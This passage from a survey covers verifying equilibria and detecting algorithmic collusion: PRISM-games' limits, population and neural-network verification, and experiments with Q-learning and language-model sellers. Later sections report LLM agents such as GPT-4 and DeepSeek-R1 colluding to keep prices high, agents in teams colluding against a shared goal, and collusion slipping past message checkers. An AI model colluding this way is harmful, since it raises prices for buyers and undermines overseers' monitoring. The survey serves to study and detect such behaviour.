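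In 2022 the group added correlated equilibria. In a correlated equilibrium, a trusted device draws a joint action at random and tells each player only its own action, and no player can gain by disobeying, given what its instruction reveals about the others' actions. For sellers, the device might be a pricing service they all subscribe to. These equilibrium conditions are linear in the probabilities of the joint actions, so a linear program can find the best correlated equilibrium of a payoff table without listing the other equilibria.

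Computing correlated equilibria instead of Nash equilibria usually saves time, but not always. In *Finite-horizon Equilibria for Neuro-symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games*, Yan, Santos and colleagues (2022) timed both using components from PRISM-games. On a model of two aircraft avoiding a collision, with 36,639 states, Nash equilibria took 26.7 seconds and correlated equilibria took 5.8. On a parking problem with 386 states, Nash equilibria took 1.4 seconds and correlated equilibria took 4.9.

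### Does a low total rule out collusion?

In the pricing game, every High price raises the sellers' total by 3, so the total measures how often the sellers charge High. For a market that may close after any round, the query is

⟨⟨seller₁ : seller₂⟩⟩ max=? ( R profit₁ [ F closed ] + R profit₂ [ F closed ] ).

Suppose the answer is the total the sellers earn by always charging Low. If that total really were the highest of any subgame-perfect equilibrium, no such equilibrium could contain a High price, and the proof would be complete.

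The two-round market with price wars, without discounting, is a simple test. If wars are impossible, both sellers charge Low in both rounds, and PRISM-games gets this right. Let P be the action that starts a war. A seller that plays P still gets 0, but a seller that charges High or Low against P gets −1.

| | Seller 2: High | Seller 2: Low | Seller 2: P |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Seller 1: High** | 6, 6 | 1, 8 | −1, 0 |
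| **Seller 1: Low** | 8, 1 | 3, 3 | −1, 0 |
| **Seller 1: P** | 0, −1 | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

In the collusive plan, both sellers again charge High in the first round. In the second, they charge Low if both charged High and play P otherwise. Each seller earns 6 + 3 = 9 under the plan, while a seller that undercuts in the first round earns 8 + 0 = 8. The plan is still subgame-perfect, and the sellers earn 18 in total.

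PRISM-games' algorithm begins with the second round, where it finds three equilibria:

- both sellers charge Low, for a total of 6;
- both play P, for a total of 0;
- each charges Low with probability 1/4 and plays P with probability 3/4, also for a total of 0.

It keeps the first of these, whatever happened in the first round. The first-round table is then the one above with 3 added to every payoff. This doesn't change anyone's incentives, so the algorithm finds the same three equilibria and again chooses Low. It reports a total of 12, or 6 for each seller. The collusive plan requires the sellers to follow a bad equilibrium after a deviation, but the algorithm has already discarded that equilibrium by the time it reaches the first round.

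Recording past prices in the state does not help here, although it let a memoryless check find collusion in the repeated game. The algorithm would then examine nine second-round states, one for each pair of first-round prices, and choose Low in all of them. Correlated equilibria do not help either, because both sellers also charge Low in the best correlated equilibrium of the second round.

When the market has no fixed end, the method fails even without price wars. If the original market closes after each round with probability 0.1, δ is 0.9. Value iteration starts with a market of one round, in which both sellers charge Low. In a market of two rounds they charge Low twice, and so on, so the computed total approaches 6/(1 − 0.9) = 60. But this market has a subgame-perfect equilibrium with a total of 120, in which both sellers charge High until someone charges Low, and then charge Low forever.

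This happens because each stage of value iteration analyses a market with a known final round, which prevents collusion. The algorithm therefore settles on Low prices at every δ and misses that collusion becomes possible at δ = 0.4.

### What the correctness theorem covers

This seems to contradict the 2020 paper, which has a theorem that value iteration, run for long enough, yields a subgame-perfect social-welfare equilibrium up to a tolerance ε. However, Kwiatkowska and colleagues define social-welfare equilibria only for games with a single round. For longer games the term could have several meanings:

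- **The highest total from the start of the game.** In the price-war game this is 18, and the tool's answer of 12 is wrong.
- **The highest total after every history.** No profile in the price-war game meets this condition. A total of 18 requires a war after a deviation, when charging Low would pay more.
- **The highest total in each table, given the choices already made for later rounds.** The answer of 12 is then correct, but only because the definition describes the algorithm.

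The proof gives a detailed argument that no player can gain more than ε by deviating. Its only claim about the total is that the algorithm picks the best equilibrium of each table. That supports the last of these readings, which is too weak to rule out collusion.

Yan and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the 2020 paper, state in their 2022 paper that the tool's method for a fixed number of steps optimises only locally. They prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large. In their example, part of the game has one equilibrium that gives the two players 0 and 8, and another that gives them 5 and 2. Working backwards, the algorithm keeps the first because its total, 8, is higher. Player 1 would get nothing from that equilibrium, so it steers the game elsewhere, and the players end up with a total of 2 + φ, where φ can be any negative number. If the algorithm had kept the second equilibrium,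 the total would have been 7.

For games with a fixed number of rounds, they also give an exact method, in which they write the equilibrium conditions for every possible history as one nonlinear program and maximise the total from the start. In the price-war game this would give 18. But the program grows exponentially with the number of rounds, so they propose a faster method that starts from some equilibrium and repeatedly improves the plan along one history, leaving the rest unchanged. In a parking problem where one of two vehicles earns a bonus for a detour, the faster method raised the total from −5.0 to −4.5.

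The faster method never lowers the total, but it can get stuck. Suppose it starts with Low prices throughout the price-war game. It can reach a total of 15 by making war the response to a first round in which both sellers charge Low. Seller 2 then charges High in the first round to avoid the war, while seller 1 charges Low. A total of 18 requires war to follow undercutting by either seller, but each step changes the response to only one pair of prices, and changing the response to one seller's undercutting brings no gain by itself.

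PRISM-games can refute the claim that no equilibrium is collusive but cannot prove it. If it reports a high total for a market with a fixed number of rounds, it also gives strategies that form a collusive equilibrium. A low total does not prove the claim because it describes only one equilibrium, in which the sellers never threaten each other with anything worse than the best available future.

### When the probabilities are uncertain

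He and Parker let the modeller give an interval for each probability instead of an exact number. They define a robust Nash equilibrium as a profile that is a Nash equilibrium for every choice of probabilities within the intervals.

Such a profile may not exist, even if every exact version of the model has an equilibrium. In He and Parker's example, player 2 chooses between two actions, which lead to its goal with probabilities p and q. The intervals for p and q overlap, so either could be larger. Player 2 should always take the first action if p is larger and the second if q is larger, so no strategy, randomised or not, is best in both cases.

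He and Parker compute robust results by adding an imaginary player called nature, which chooses the probabilities after the real players have chosen their actions. In a zero-sum game, nature has the same objective as player 2, so the two can act as one player and the existing algorithm applies.

For equilibrium queries, nature becomes a third player that tries to minimise the other two players' total. Every robust equilibrium of the original game is an equilibrium of this larger game, but the converse can fail, because the probabilities that minimise the total may not be the ones that give a player the largest gain from deviating. For each candidate, the tool therefore computes the most each player could gain by deviating under any allowed probabilities, and it discards the candidate if either player's gain exceeds ε. If no candidate is left in some state, the algorithm stops early.

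Berthon and colleagues thought it too early to implement robust methods, but He and Parker have implemented them in PRISM-games for two players or coalitions. They reran the 2020 case studies with small intervals around the original probabilities. Zero-sum queries took at most about twice as long as before. Equilibrium queries often slowed down far more, as the table shows for intervals of ±0.01. The value is either the sum of the robots' probabilities of reaching their goals in time without crashing, or the expected number of messages that the users of a shared channel send.

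| Model | States | Time, exact (s) | Time, intervals (s) | Value, exact | Value, intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots, 4 × 4 grid, 4 steps | 226 | 0.26 | 0.60 | 1.55 | 1.50 |
| Robots, 8 × 8 grid, 8 steps | 3,970 | 1.03 | 55 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Robots, 12 × 12 grid, 12 steps | 20,450 | 8.6 | 2,896 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Shared channel, energy 10 | 10,591 | 578 | 614 | 26.10 | 25.88 |
| Shared channel, energy 15 | 33,886 | 1,148 | 6,109 | 34.35 | 34.06 |

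On the largest grid, an error of one percentage point in each probability lowers the robots' total by nearly a fifth, because the errors add up over 12 steps. A value computed from estimated probabilities can therefore be far from the true value, even if it looks exact.

Robust equilibria are useful for recommending strategies to players, since the recommendation stays sound if the estimates are slightly wrong. They are much less useful for ruling out collusion. Suppose a verifier knows only that δ lies between 0.35 and 0.45. No equilibrium is collusive at 0.35, and a robust equilibrium has to be an equilibrium there, so no robust equilibrium is collusive. But if the true value is 0.45, the sellers can sustain High prices, and they may know their market better than the verifier. To rule out collusion, the verifier has to show that no equilibrium is collusive at any δ in the range, including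 equilibria that exist at only one value.

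## Populations of unknown size and neural-network policies

PRISM-games computes equilibria between two or a few sides whose options the modeller has listed in full. A real market may contain hundreds of pricing agents, and their number may be unknown in advance. The agents' policies may also be neural networks, whose behaviour no one has written down as rules. Verifiers can prove some claims for populations of every size, and some for systems that contain neural networks, but few of these claims concern equilibria.

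### How the model grows

If ten sellers each choose among ten prices, every round has 10^10 possible joint actions, and a payoff table must list ten payoffs for each one, one per seller. An eleventh seller multiplies the number of joint actions by ten. If each state records the last price each seller charged, there are also 10^10 states, each with its own payoff table.

When the sellers are interchangeable, the model can record how many charge each price instead of who charges what. Ten sellers can divide among ten prices in only 92,378 ways. A hundred sellers can do so in about 4 trillion ways, which is far fewer than 10^100 but still too many for the tools described so far. Counting also loses track of which seller charged which price, so a strategy can't punish only the seller who went Low. "High until someone goes Low" still works because it depends only on whether anyone went Low.

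### Proofs for every population size

Parameterised verification does not fix the number of agents. If S(n) is the system with n copies of the same agent, the verifier must determine whether S(n) satisfies the property φ, written S(n) ⊨ φ, for every n. This means settling infinitely many model-checking problems at once.

No algorithm can decide in general whether a property holds for every population size. Kouvaros and Lomuscio, in *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms*, credit this result to a 1986 paper by Krzysztof Apt and Dexter Kozen. If n agents in a row each store one cell of a computer's memory, together they can run any program until it needs more than n cells. A program that eventually halts will do so in some large enough population, so an algorithm that could decide whether any population ever reaches the halting state would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

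*Finding Cut-Offs in Leaderless Rendez-Vous Protocols is Easy* (2020) points out that many questions become decidable when the agents are finite-state and indistinguishable, because the number of agents in each state then describes the whole system. Decidability can also depend on timing. *Parameterized Verification of Algorithms for Oblivious Robots on a Ring* (Sangnier, Sznajder and colleagues, 2017) shows that safety for robots on a ring of unknown size is decidable if they all move in step but undecidable if each moves at its own pace.

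The simplest positive result is a cutoff, a population size c such that checking populations up to c gives the answer for all larger ones. However, *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (2013) notes that a system may not have a cutoff.

Counter abstraction replaces the whole family of systems with one finite model. *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2015) uses a model that keeps the few agents the formula mentions and merges all the others into one abstract agent. The abstract agent records which local states the merged agents occupy, but not how many are in each. When one of them leaves a state, the model therefore allows the state to be either empty or still occupied.

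Suppose any number of sellers start at High, and each may switch to Low only after seeing another seller charge Low. The abstract model starts with only High occupied. No seller can switch, so the search ends after one state, which proves that prices stay High in a market of any size.

Kouvaros and Lomuscio prove that a formula true of the abstract model is true of every larger population, but the converse can fail. For example, if sellers can cut their price from High to Low at any time and never raise it, price cuts must eventually stop with any number of sellers, because each seller can make at most one. In the abstract model, however, some other seller can always remain at High after a cut, so cuts can continue forever and the check fails.

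### A swarm case study

Kouvaros and Lomuscio apply their method to the alpha algorithm, which is meant to keep a swarm of robots together. Each robot has a short-range wireless sensor and counts as connected if at least α others are in range. A connected robot moves forward. If it loses its connection, it turns around and keeps going until it is connected again, then makes a random 90-degree turn and resumes normal motion. The requirement is that every robot knows it will be connected infinitely often.

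On the smallest grid, two squares by two, a robot has 4 positions, 4 directions, 2 modes of motion and 2 connection states, which makes 64 combinations, ignoring the bookkeeping that synchronizes the robots. Ten robots therefore have up to 64^10, or 2^60, joint states. Each state of the abstract agent is a non-empty set of the 64 combinations, so it has 2^64 − 1 possible states, about 16 times as many. But this number stays the same even for a thousand robots, and a search may reach only a small fraction of these states.

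Checks with a fixed number of robots have shown that the algorithm can fail. *Symmetry Reduction Enables Model Checking of More Complex Emergent Behaviours* (2015) describes a run in which all the robots end up moving south forever and one of them never rejoins the swarm. One such run refutes the claim that the algorithm works for every population size.

Some properties hold only in large populations. In their paper on emergent properties, Kouvaros and Lomuscio define an emergence threshold as a number t such that φ holds in every population of t or more agents. Their procedure always determines whether a threshold exists, and finds one if it does. This does not contradict the undecidability result, because their model is narrower. The robots move in a finite arena, and each reacts to which actions its neighbours take but not to how many neighbours take them. Sellers that respond to the average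 price therefore do not fit this model.

A similar approach can handle faults. According to *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018), Kouvaros and Lomuscio also injected faults into the alpha algorithm to find the ratio of faulty to working robots at which a swarm stops meeting its specification.

### Equilibria in populations of any size

In all these methods, the agents follow a fixed protocol or choose freely among permitted moves, and the models contain no payoffs. *SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) explicitly distinguishes its question, whether an unsafe state is reachable for some number of agents, from whether an agent has a strategy to prevent it. Equilibrium claims are even further from reachability because they also depend on the agents' payoffs.

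For simple games, a proof by hand can cover every population size. The pricing game extends to n sellers if each High price costs its seller 2, as before, and gives the other sellers 5 to share equally. The counting argument for two sellers still works, with n conditions added up instead of two. For every n, no equilibrium contains a High price when δ is below 0.4, and "High until someone goes Low, then Low forever" is an equilibrium when δ is 0.4 or higher.

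In other markets, whether collusion is possible depends on the number of sellers. Suppose sellers have no costs, buyers spend up to 10 a round and all go to the cheapest seller, and sellers with equal prices split the sales. If all n sellers charge the maximum, each earns 10/n a round. A seller who undercuts slightly earns almost 10 once, then nothing if the others respond by cutting their prices to zero. High prices are therefore sustainable when n ≤ 1/(1−δ), which at δ = 0.9 means up to ten sellers. With eleven or more sellers, none of whom randomise, the growth argument from the two-seller game shows that no equilibrium yields any profit. The claim "no equilibrium is collusive" thus has an emergence threshold of 11, but calculating it requires knowing the payoffs and δ.

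### Replacing the crowd with an average

Mean-field game theory deals with equilibria in large populations. Jean-Michel Lasry and Pierre-Louis Lions developed it in the mid-2000s, and Minyi Huang, Roland Malhamé and Peter Caines did so independently. It models the population as infinitely many agents, each responding to the distribution of the others' behaviour and too small to affect it. An equilibrium is a distribution that results when every agent responds optimally to it, so the verifier analyses one agent and one distribution instead of n agents.

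A one-round example shows what the approximation guarantees for a finite population. Suppose a seller's profit depends on its own price and on the share of its rivals that charge High, and a change of x in that share changes the profit by at most Kx. In the mean-field equilibrium, each seller independently charges High with probability q. Among n sellers, the actual share differs from q by at most 1/(2√(n−1)) on average. The expected profit from each price is therefore off by at most K/(2√(n−1)), and a comparison between two prices by at most twice that. So no seller can gain more than

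K/√(n−1)

by deviating, and the mean-field equilibrium is an ε-Nash equilibrium of the finite game for this ε. With K = 5 and 101 sellers, ε is 0.5. To bring it down to 0.001 would take about 25 million sellers. The bound is often loose, but under similar smoothness conditions the standard results for longer games also shrink in proportion to 1/√n.

The guarantee makes a mean-field equilibrium an approximate equilibrium of the finite game, but it does not imply that every equilibrium of the finite game resembles a mean-field one, and the n-seller pricing game is a counterexample. In the mean-field version, one seller's price cannot change the average, so nobody reacts to it and charging Low is best at every δ. A verifier using this version would conclude that prices stay Low. Yet at δ = 0.9 the finite game has an equilibrium with High prices throughout for every n, however large, because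 rivals see each undercut and respond.

The approximation suits markets where sellers observe only a noisy average and a single price cut goes unnoticed. When software can monitor every rival's price, a verifier who relies on the approximation may miss the collusive equilibria.

### Networks that perceive

Neural networks cause a different problem because their inputs are often continuous, so even a system of two agents can have infinitely many states. *Strategy Synthesis for Zero-Sum Neuro-Symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2022) addresses a restricted case in which each agent uses a neural network for perception. The network classifies what the agent observes into finitely many categories, called percepts, which help determine which actions are available and what happens next. The paper's algorithm, rather than the network, computes the strategy.

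The algorithm divides the continuous space into regions whose points all produce the same percepts. If the network uses ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, these regions have flat sides and linear inequalities can describe them. The algorithm then splits the regions until all points in a region lead to the same next regions under each joint action. It can then treat each region as a single state and run value iteration.

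In the example, two cars move around a square that their perception divides into 16 cells. The first car tries to park and the second tries to crash into it. Yan and colleagues describe a network with one hidden layer of ten neurons for locating the cars, but the game they solved used a simpler classifier with straight grid lines. Solving the game took 46 rounds of value iteration and 3,825 seconds, and ended with 4,096 regions for each of the first car's two possible parking spots. As with PRISM-games, stopping when the values barely change does not guarantee a small error.

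That game was zero-sum, but the finite-horizon method of Yan and colleagues, which corrects PRISM-games' local choice of equilibria, also handles agents with separate goals. Only finitely many states are reachable from a fixed starting state in a fixed number of steps, so the method runs the network on each one. It works for any network and doesn't need to divide the input space, but the result covers only that starting state.

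In the aircraft example, neural networks with seven hidden layers of 45 neurons each give each pilot one of nine instructions every second, such as "do not climb". The pilot then chooses an acceleration. In the most uncertain version, the model had 251 states with two seconds to go, 3,174 with three and 36,639 with four. Building the largest model took about 25 minutes, far longer than finding an equilibrium in it.

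The equilibria show when the pilots have a reason to obey. Both follow the instructions when little time is left, but when there is more time and fuel is among their objectives, one pilot ignores an instruction in order to save fuel. A check that assumed the pilots obey would not have revealed this.

Both methods assume that an agent's strategy can depend on the full state, including details missing from its network's output. A learned pricing policy differs more fundamentally because the network's output determines the action, so the verifier must check a given strategy profile instead of computing one.

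### Exploitability

Exploitability measures how far a given profile is from equilibrium. Player i's possible gain is

max over σᵢ′ of uᵢ(σᵢ′, σ₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(σᵢ, σ₋ᵢ),

the difference between what it could earn with a best response and what it earns now. Here the exploitability of the profile is the largest such gain among the players, though some researchers use the sum. A profile is an ε-Nash equilibrium exactly when its exploitability is at most ε.

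A common way to estimate exploitability is to hold the other policies fixed and train a new policy against them. The new policy's gain is a lower bound on exploitability. Suppose two sellers play tit for tat at δ = 0.3. A search might find the deviation "go Low once, then return to High", which gains 2 now and loses 1.5 in the next round, a net gain of 0.5. But charging Low forever gains more, about 0.71. Even if the search found no profitable deviation, one could still exist.

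A certificate needs an upper bound on what any deviation could earn. One way to get it is to find a bounded function V that assigns a number to every state s of the fixed rivals and satisfies

V(s) ≥ r(s, a) + δV(s′)

for every state s and action a, where r is the deviator's immediate payoff and s′ the next state. If chance determines s′, V(s′) is an expected value. No strategy that starts in s can then earn more than V(s), because each payoff uses up at least as much of V as it is worth. The function V can come from anywhere, including another neural network. Only the inequalities need proof.

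Against tit for tat, the state is the price that the rival is about to charge. At δ = 0.5, V(High) = 12 and V(Low) = 7 satisfy all four inequalities:

- From High, charging High gives 6 + 0.5 × 12 = 12, and charging Low gives 8 + 0.5 × 7 = 11.5.
- From Low, charging High gives 1 + 0.5 × 12 = 7, and charging Low gives 3 + 0.5 × 7 = 6.5.

A seller playing tit for tat against tit for tat already earns the maximum of 12, so it can't gain by switching strategies, and the pair's exploitability is zero.

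The same check can work for a neural network with few possible inputs. If two sellers each choose from 16 prices and the network reads the last two rounds, there are 65,536 possible inputs, so the verifier can run the network on all of them and solve the resulting decision problem. If the network reads ten rounds, there are about 10^24 inputs, and the verifier has to prove the inequalities for whole regions of inputs at once. Rough bounds on the network's output then make the certified gain larger than the true gain.

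A profile with low exploitability can still be unsafe. The tit-for-tat sellers have an exploitability of zero at δ = 0.5 and collude in every round. A certificate of low exploitability would give a regulator reason to expect the High prices to last. The certificate also covers only one profile, so it cannot support the claim that no equilibrium is collusive.

### Language-model agents

Language-model agents lack two of the inputs that an equilibrium check requires: a usable finite model and a payoff function. A text of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can take 10^5,000 forms, and there is no agreed way to group them into states that behave alike. An operator can instruct an agent to maximise profit, but this does not guarantee that the agent's choices will follow from that goal.

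Verifiers can still prove properties of the rules that surround such agents. In *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design*, Wang, Chen and Gong (2026) consider a manager that gives the same task to several agents, some of which an attacker may control. Their rule selects the answer that is most similar to a sufficiently large subset of the others. They prove a lower bound on how similar the selected answer is to the correct one. The proof doesn't need a model of how the agents reason, but the rule relies on most of them being honest and giving similar answers. The theorem doesn't cover whether the agents have an incentive to be honest.

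Another option is to check messages as the agents send them. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, place a program between negotiating agents that compares each message with a formal protocol. In bargaining, for example, turn numbers must increase by one, the claimed shares of any item cannot add up to more than the whole, and nobody can move the deadline. The program sends back any message that breaks a firm rule and forwards suspicious but legal ones with a note.

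Albayaydh and Zhao ran 30 trials per condition with two small models. In their main test, two copies of the same model divide 100 units each of items A and B. One agent values A at 2 a unit and B at 1, and the other has the opposite values. The best division gives each agent all of its preferred item, for a joint value of 400. Splitting both items evenly yields 300, or 75 per cent of the best joint value.

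| Model | Condition | Agreements | Mean share of best value, when agreed | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Free conversation | 90% | 0.753 | 0.102 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Protocol, no checks | 100% | 0.758 | 0.152 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Protocol with checks | 100% | 0.782 | 0.083 |
| Llama 4 Scout 17B | Free conversation | 93.3% | 0.761 | 0.093 |
| Llama 4 Scout 17B | Protocol, no checks | 100% | 0.835 | 0.066 |
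| Llama 4 Scout 17B | Protocol with checks | 100% | 0.828 | 0.058 |

The 90 per cent figure is probably too low, because two of the three apparent failures were agreements that the scoring software had missed. The checks made results more consistent for the smaller model. For the larger one, the drop from 0.066 to 0.058 is small enough to be chance, and the average hardly changed. In a third task, three agents had to agree on how to divide five jobs and succeeded in only 1 of 24 attempts.

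A separate test with a Vickrey auction illustrates the problem with payoffs. Because the winner pays only the second-highest bid, bidding one's true value is never worse than any other bid. The bidder with the highest value, 90, won every time with both models. Llama 4 Scout bid exactly 90 in all 30 trials, but Llama 3.1 did so only once, with bids ranging from 75 to 100. Albayaydh and Zhao conclude that a mechanism's incentive guarantee does not automatically carry over to the agents that use it. However, the test is weaker evidence of irrational play than this conclusion suggests. If the rivals bid close to their own values of 40 and 65, every bid between 75 and 100 wins at the same price, so Llama 3.1's inaccuracy did not reduce its payoff.

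A message checker can enforce rules of conduct, because a violation shows up at a definite point in the conversation. It could even enforce φ in the pricing game by holding back both prices and rejecting them if both are High. But an equilibrium property depends on what the agents would have earned by acting differently, which the messages of one conversation don't show. Two sellers playing tit for tat, for example, can send valid messages forever. Albayaydh and Zhao similarly acknowledge that the program cannot detect manipulation that stays within the permitted format.

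Sanctions at run time go further because they change what the agents gain. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had language models run competing firms that could collude by dividing up the market. A monitoring program looked for signs of collusion in public market data and applied penalties from a published list. Severe collusion fell from 50 per cent of 90 runs to 5.6 per cent. Prohibiting collusion in the prompt, without penalties, brought no reliable improvement.

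These penalties resemble the rewards in equilibrium design, except that nobody computed the equilibria of the modified game. A verifier could in principle compute them, because the experimenters knew the firms' profits and the list of penalties. The equilibria would predict the models' behaviour only if the models responded to penalties as profit-maximising firms would, and 90 runs cannot establish that for every market or later model.

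## Experiments with agents that learn to set prices

An equilibrium check predicts prices only if the sellers end up in or near an equilibrium. Pricing software often learns by trial and error, which does not always lead to an equilibrium. Economists have therefore run learning programs against each other in simulated markets. In this section, a collusive outcome is one in which prices or profits exceed their one-round equilibrium level. Economists often use "collusion" more narrowly, to mean high prices that sellers sustain by punishing anyone who undercuts them.

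### Q-learning sellers

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, set off much of this work with sellers that use Q-learning. A Q-learning program keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for every state s and action a. The entry estimates the total discounted profit from taking action a in state s and choosing well afterwards. If the action earns π and leads to state s′, the program updates the entry:

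Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [π + δ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)].

The learning rate α determines how far one result moves the estimate. The program usually takes the action with the highest entry, but sometimes tries a random one, with a probability that shrinks towards zero over time.

In the main experiment, two sellers each chose from 15 prices and remembered only the last pair of prices. That gives 225 states and 3,375 table entries for each seller. The discount factor δ was 0.95. A session ended when neither seller's preferred price in any state had changed for 100,000 rounds.

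Calvano and colleagues measured the result by

Δ = (average profit − one-round equilibrium profit) / (monopoly profit − one-round equilibrium profit),

so 0 is the competitive outcome and 1 is full collusion. Across all their settings for learning and experimentation, Δ averaged between 0.7 and 0.9. In one representative setting it was 0.85 with two sellers, 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four.

Learning was slow. In the middle of the range of settings, sessions took about 850,000 rounds on average, which would be eight years if prices changed every five minutes. Profits began to rise much earlier, though, and a firm could train its software in a simulation first.

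To find out what kept prices high, the researchers forced one seller to undercut for a single round and then let both follow their tables again. The rival cut its price too, and in most cases both returned to their old prices within five to seven rounds. When both sellers had settled on a price of 1.78, for instance, the rival cut its price to about 1.54, and the undercutting seller lost 3 to 4 per cent of its discounted profit. Undercutting was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases. Calvano and colleagues do not regard high prices alone as proof of collusion, but they concluded that these programs had learned to punish undercutting. Extra profits were only modest when the sellers had no memory, which makes punishment impossible, or gave little weight to future profits.

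### Punishment or unfinished learning

High prices can also persist because a seller has never learned that undercutting is more profitable. Suppose δ is 0.5 in the pricing game and the rival always charges High. Charging High forever is worth 12, and charging Low forever is worth 16. But if the seller's few trials of Low happened to come while the rival was experimenting, the value in its table for Low might be only 11.5. Once experimentation has faded, the seller never tries Low again, so the error is never corrected. Against tit for tat, 12 and 11.5 would be the correct values, so one seller's table does not show whether it charges High because of a threat of retaliation or because of a mistake.

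Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of sellers in the market of Calvano and colleagues and then switched learning off. They reproduced the response to a forced undercut in almost every pair. Further tests fit the idea of a learned threat less well:

- When they forced a seller to raise its price to the monopoly level, the rival cut its price in 960 pairs. Epivent and Lambin had earlier found price wars after increases.
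- They matched each seller with a scripted rival that priced cooperatively until someone undercut it and competitively forever after. Within four rounds, 1,577 of the 2,048 sellers undercut it.
- In 914 pairs, prices reached the same long-run pattern from every one of the 225 states. The return to high prices would therefore have followed any disturbance.

None of these tests is decisive alone. A strategy can punish every departure from an agreed price, including increases, and Calvano and colleagues had reported that most of their pairs recovered from any starting state. It is more important to know whether a seller could have gained from a cleverer deviation than a single undercut.

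A small example shows why the single undercut is a weak test. Suppose δ is still 0.5 and the rival answers each undercut with one round of Low, then returns to High. A seller whose policy is always to charge High would earn 8 and then 1 if it undercut once and went straight back to that policy. Compared with earning 6 in both rounds, it gains 2 and loses 5δ, a net loss of 0.5. If it also charges Low during the punishment, it earns 8 and then 3, a net gain of 0.5, and it can do this repeatedly.

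Lopes de Moraes and De Losso computed each seller's best deviation against its partner's fixed policy. The single undercut was unprofitable in 92 per cent of pairs, but the best deviation raised discounted profit by 17.5 per cent on average. In 1,023 of the 1,024 pairs, at least one seller could gain by deviating, so those pairs were not in equilibrium.

Calvano and colleagues had reported that about half of the sessions in their representative setting ended in a Nash equilibrium, with an average loss from imperfect play of 0.2 per cent. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the difference comes from the deviations considered. They read the earlier procedure as testing single price changes along the path the sellers followed. Such a test can establish equilibrium only if it covers every history, including those off the path, as the check for subgame perfection does. Training also matters, since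 the average gain from the best deviation fell to 10.4 per cent when they retrained five pairs of sellers with the original stopping rule. Five pairs are too few to give a precise figure.

Other work also points to unfinished learning. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, Asker and colleagues found that prices fell to the competitive level when short-sighted programs also learned what other prices would have earned. Banchio and Mantegazza described how errors in two programs' estimates can become correlated and keep prices high without any threat. A theorem in *Learning to Charge More* (2025) gives conditions under which high prices persist among Q-learning sellers that stop experimenting, and a lower bound on the probability that such prices emerge.

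The evidence now suggests that these simple programs keep prices high both because the rival's reaction makes the crudest undercut unprofitable and because the programs have not found better deviations. Buyers pay the same high price whatever the reason, but a verifier who examines only equilibria will miss nearly all of these pairs of programs.

### Language models as sellers

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put GPT-4 in the same kind of market. Each seller received up to 100 rounds of past prices and its own sales and profits, along with the notes it had written in the previous round. It was not told the demand function or that its rival was a program, and the sellers could not exchange messages. Each run lasted 300 rounds, so the sellers did not need hundreds of thousands of rounds of training.

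The researchers compared two prompts, running each 21 times. Both told the model to maximise long-run profit and to explore different strategies. The first also warned against "actions which undermine profitability", while the second mentioned that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Prices exceeded the competitive level with both prompts. With the first, they were much higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and total profits came close to the monopoly level. The second prompt gave the model no new information, since sellers with the first prompt consistently answered, when asked, that undercutting usually sells more.

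Fish and colleagues tested whether the models' written plans affect their prices by restarting runs partway through and replacing a seller's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. This raised the seller's next price by about 5 per cent of the monopoly markup on average, while sentences about undercutting lowered it by about as much. Written concerns about price wars are therefore one cause of the high prices, though only 239 of some 88,000 sentences in the models' plans mentioned price wars.

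The sellers also tended to lower their prices after a rival did, more strongly with the first prompt than with the second. This is consistent with punishment, as Fish and colleagues say, but ordinary competitors match price cuts too. The researchers report that their main findings also hold for a newer model, GPT-5.2.

Real sellers would differ in more than their prompts. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) used the open model DeepSeek-R1 and varied one feature of the market at a time. They told a "patient" seller to maximise profit over a long horizon and a "myopic" seller to do so over a short one.

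| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient | 22% |
| Two myopic | About 0% |
| One patient, one myopic | 10% |
| One with more market data, one with less | 7% |
| One patient, one Q-learner with learning switched off | 2% |
| One patient, one Q-learner still learning | 8% |
| Two patient, with models of different sizes | 21% |
| Three patient | 36% |
| Four patient | 11% |
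| Five patient | 3% |

The effects of patience and data agree with the repeated-game model that Keppo and colleagues analysed beforehand. A less patient seller has more to gain from undercutting, and a seller who cannot see its rival's past prices cannot reliably punish a cut. The model gives only the direction of these effects. It did not predict that a larger and a smaller language model would collude almost as well as two equal ones, with the larger leading and the smaller following.

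Language models can also collude without raising a common price. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), the agents sold several products and chose quantities instead of prices, and they divided the market among themselves.

### Collusion inside a cooperative team

*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) audits language models for collusion within teams. Team members, unlike competing sellers, are supposed to act together, so collusion here means that some of them serve their own aims at the expense of the shared task. The agents schedule meetings, allocate software tickets or transfer hospital patients, and each group should maximise a joint reward F.

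Let x* be the outcome of normal operation and S a group of at least two agents, called the coalition. Write x_S for the coalition's choices and x̄₋S for a fixed reference choice by everyone else. The coalition is Δ-collusive, for some Δ above zero, if

F(x*) − F(x_S, x̄₋S) ≥ Δ.

The definition uses only the size of the loss, so two agents who make honest mistakes would also meet it. Nakamura and colleagues therefore add two other measures. An agent's regret is how much more reward it could have received by changing only its own choice. The coalition's advantage is the average regret of the outsiders minus the average regret of its members. Separately, another language model reads the messages and scores them from 0 to 5 for signs of collusion.

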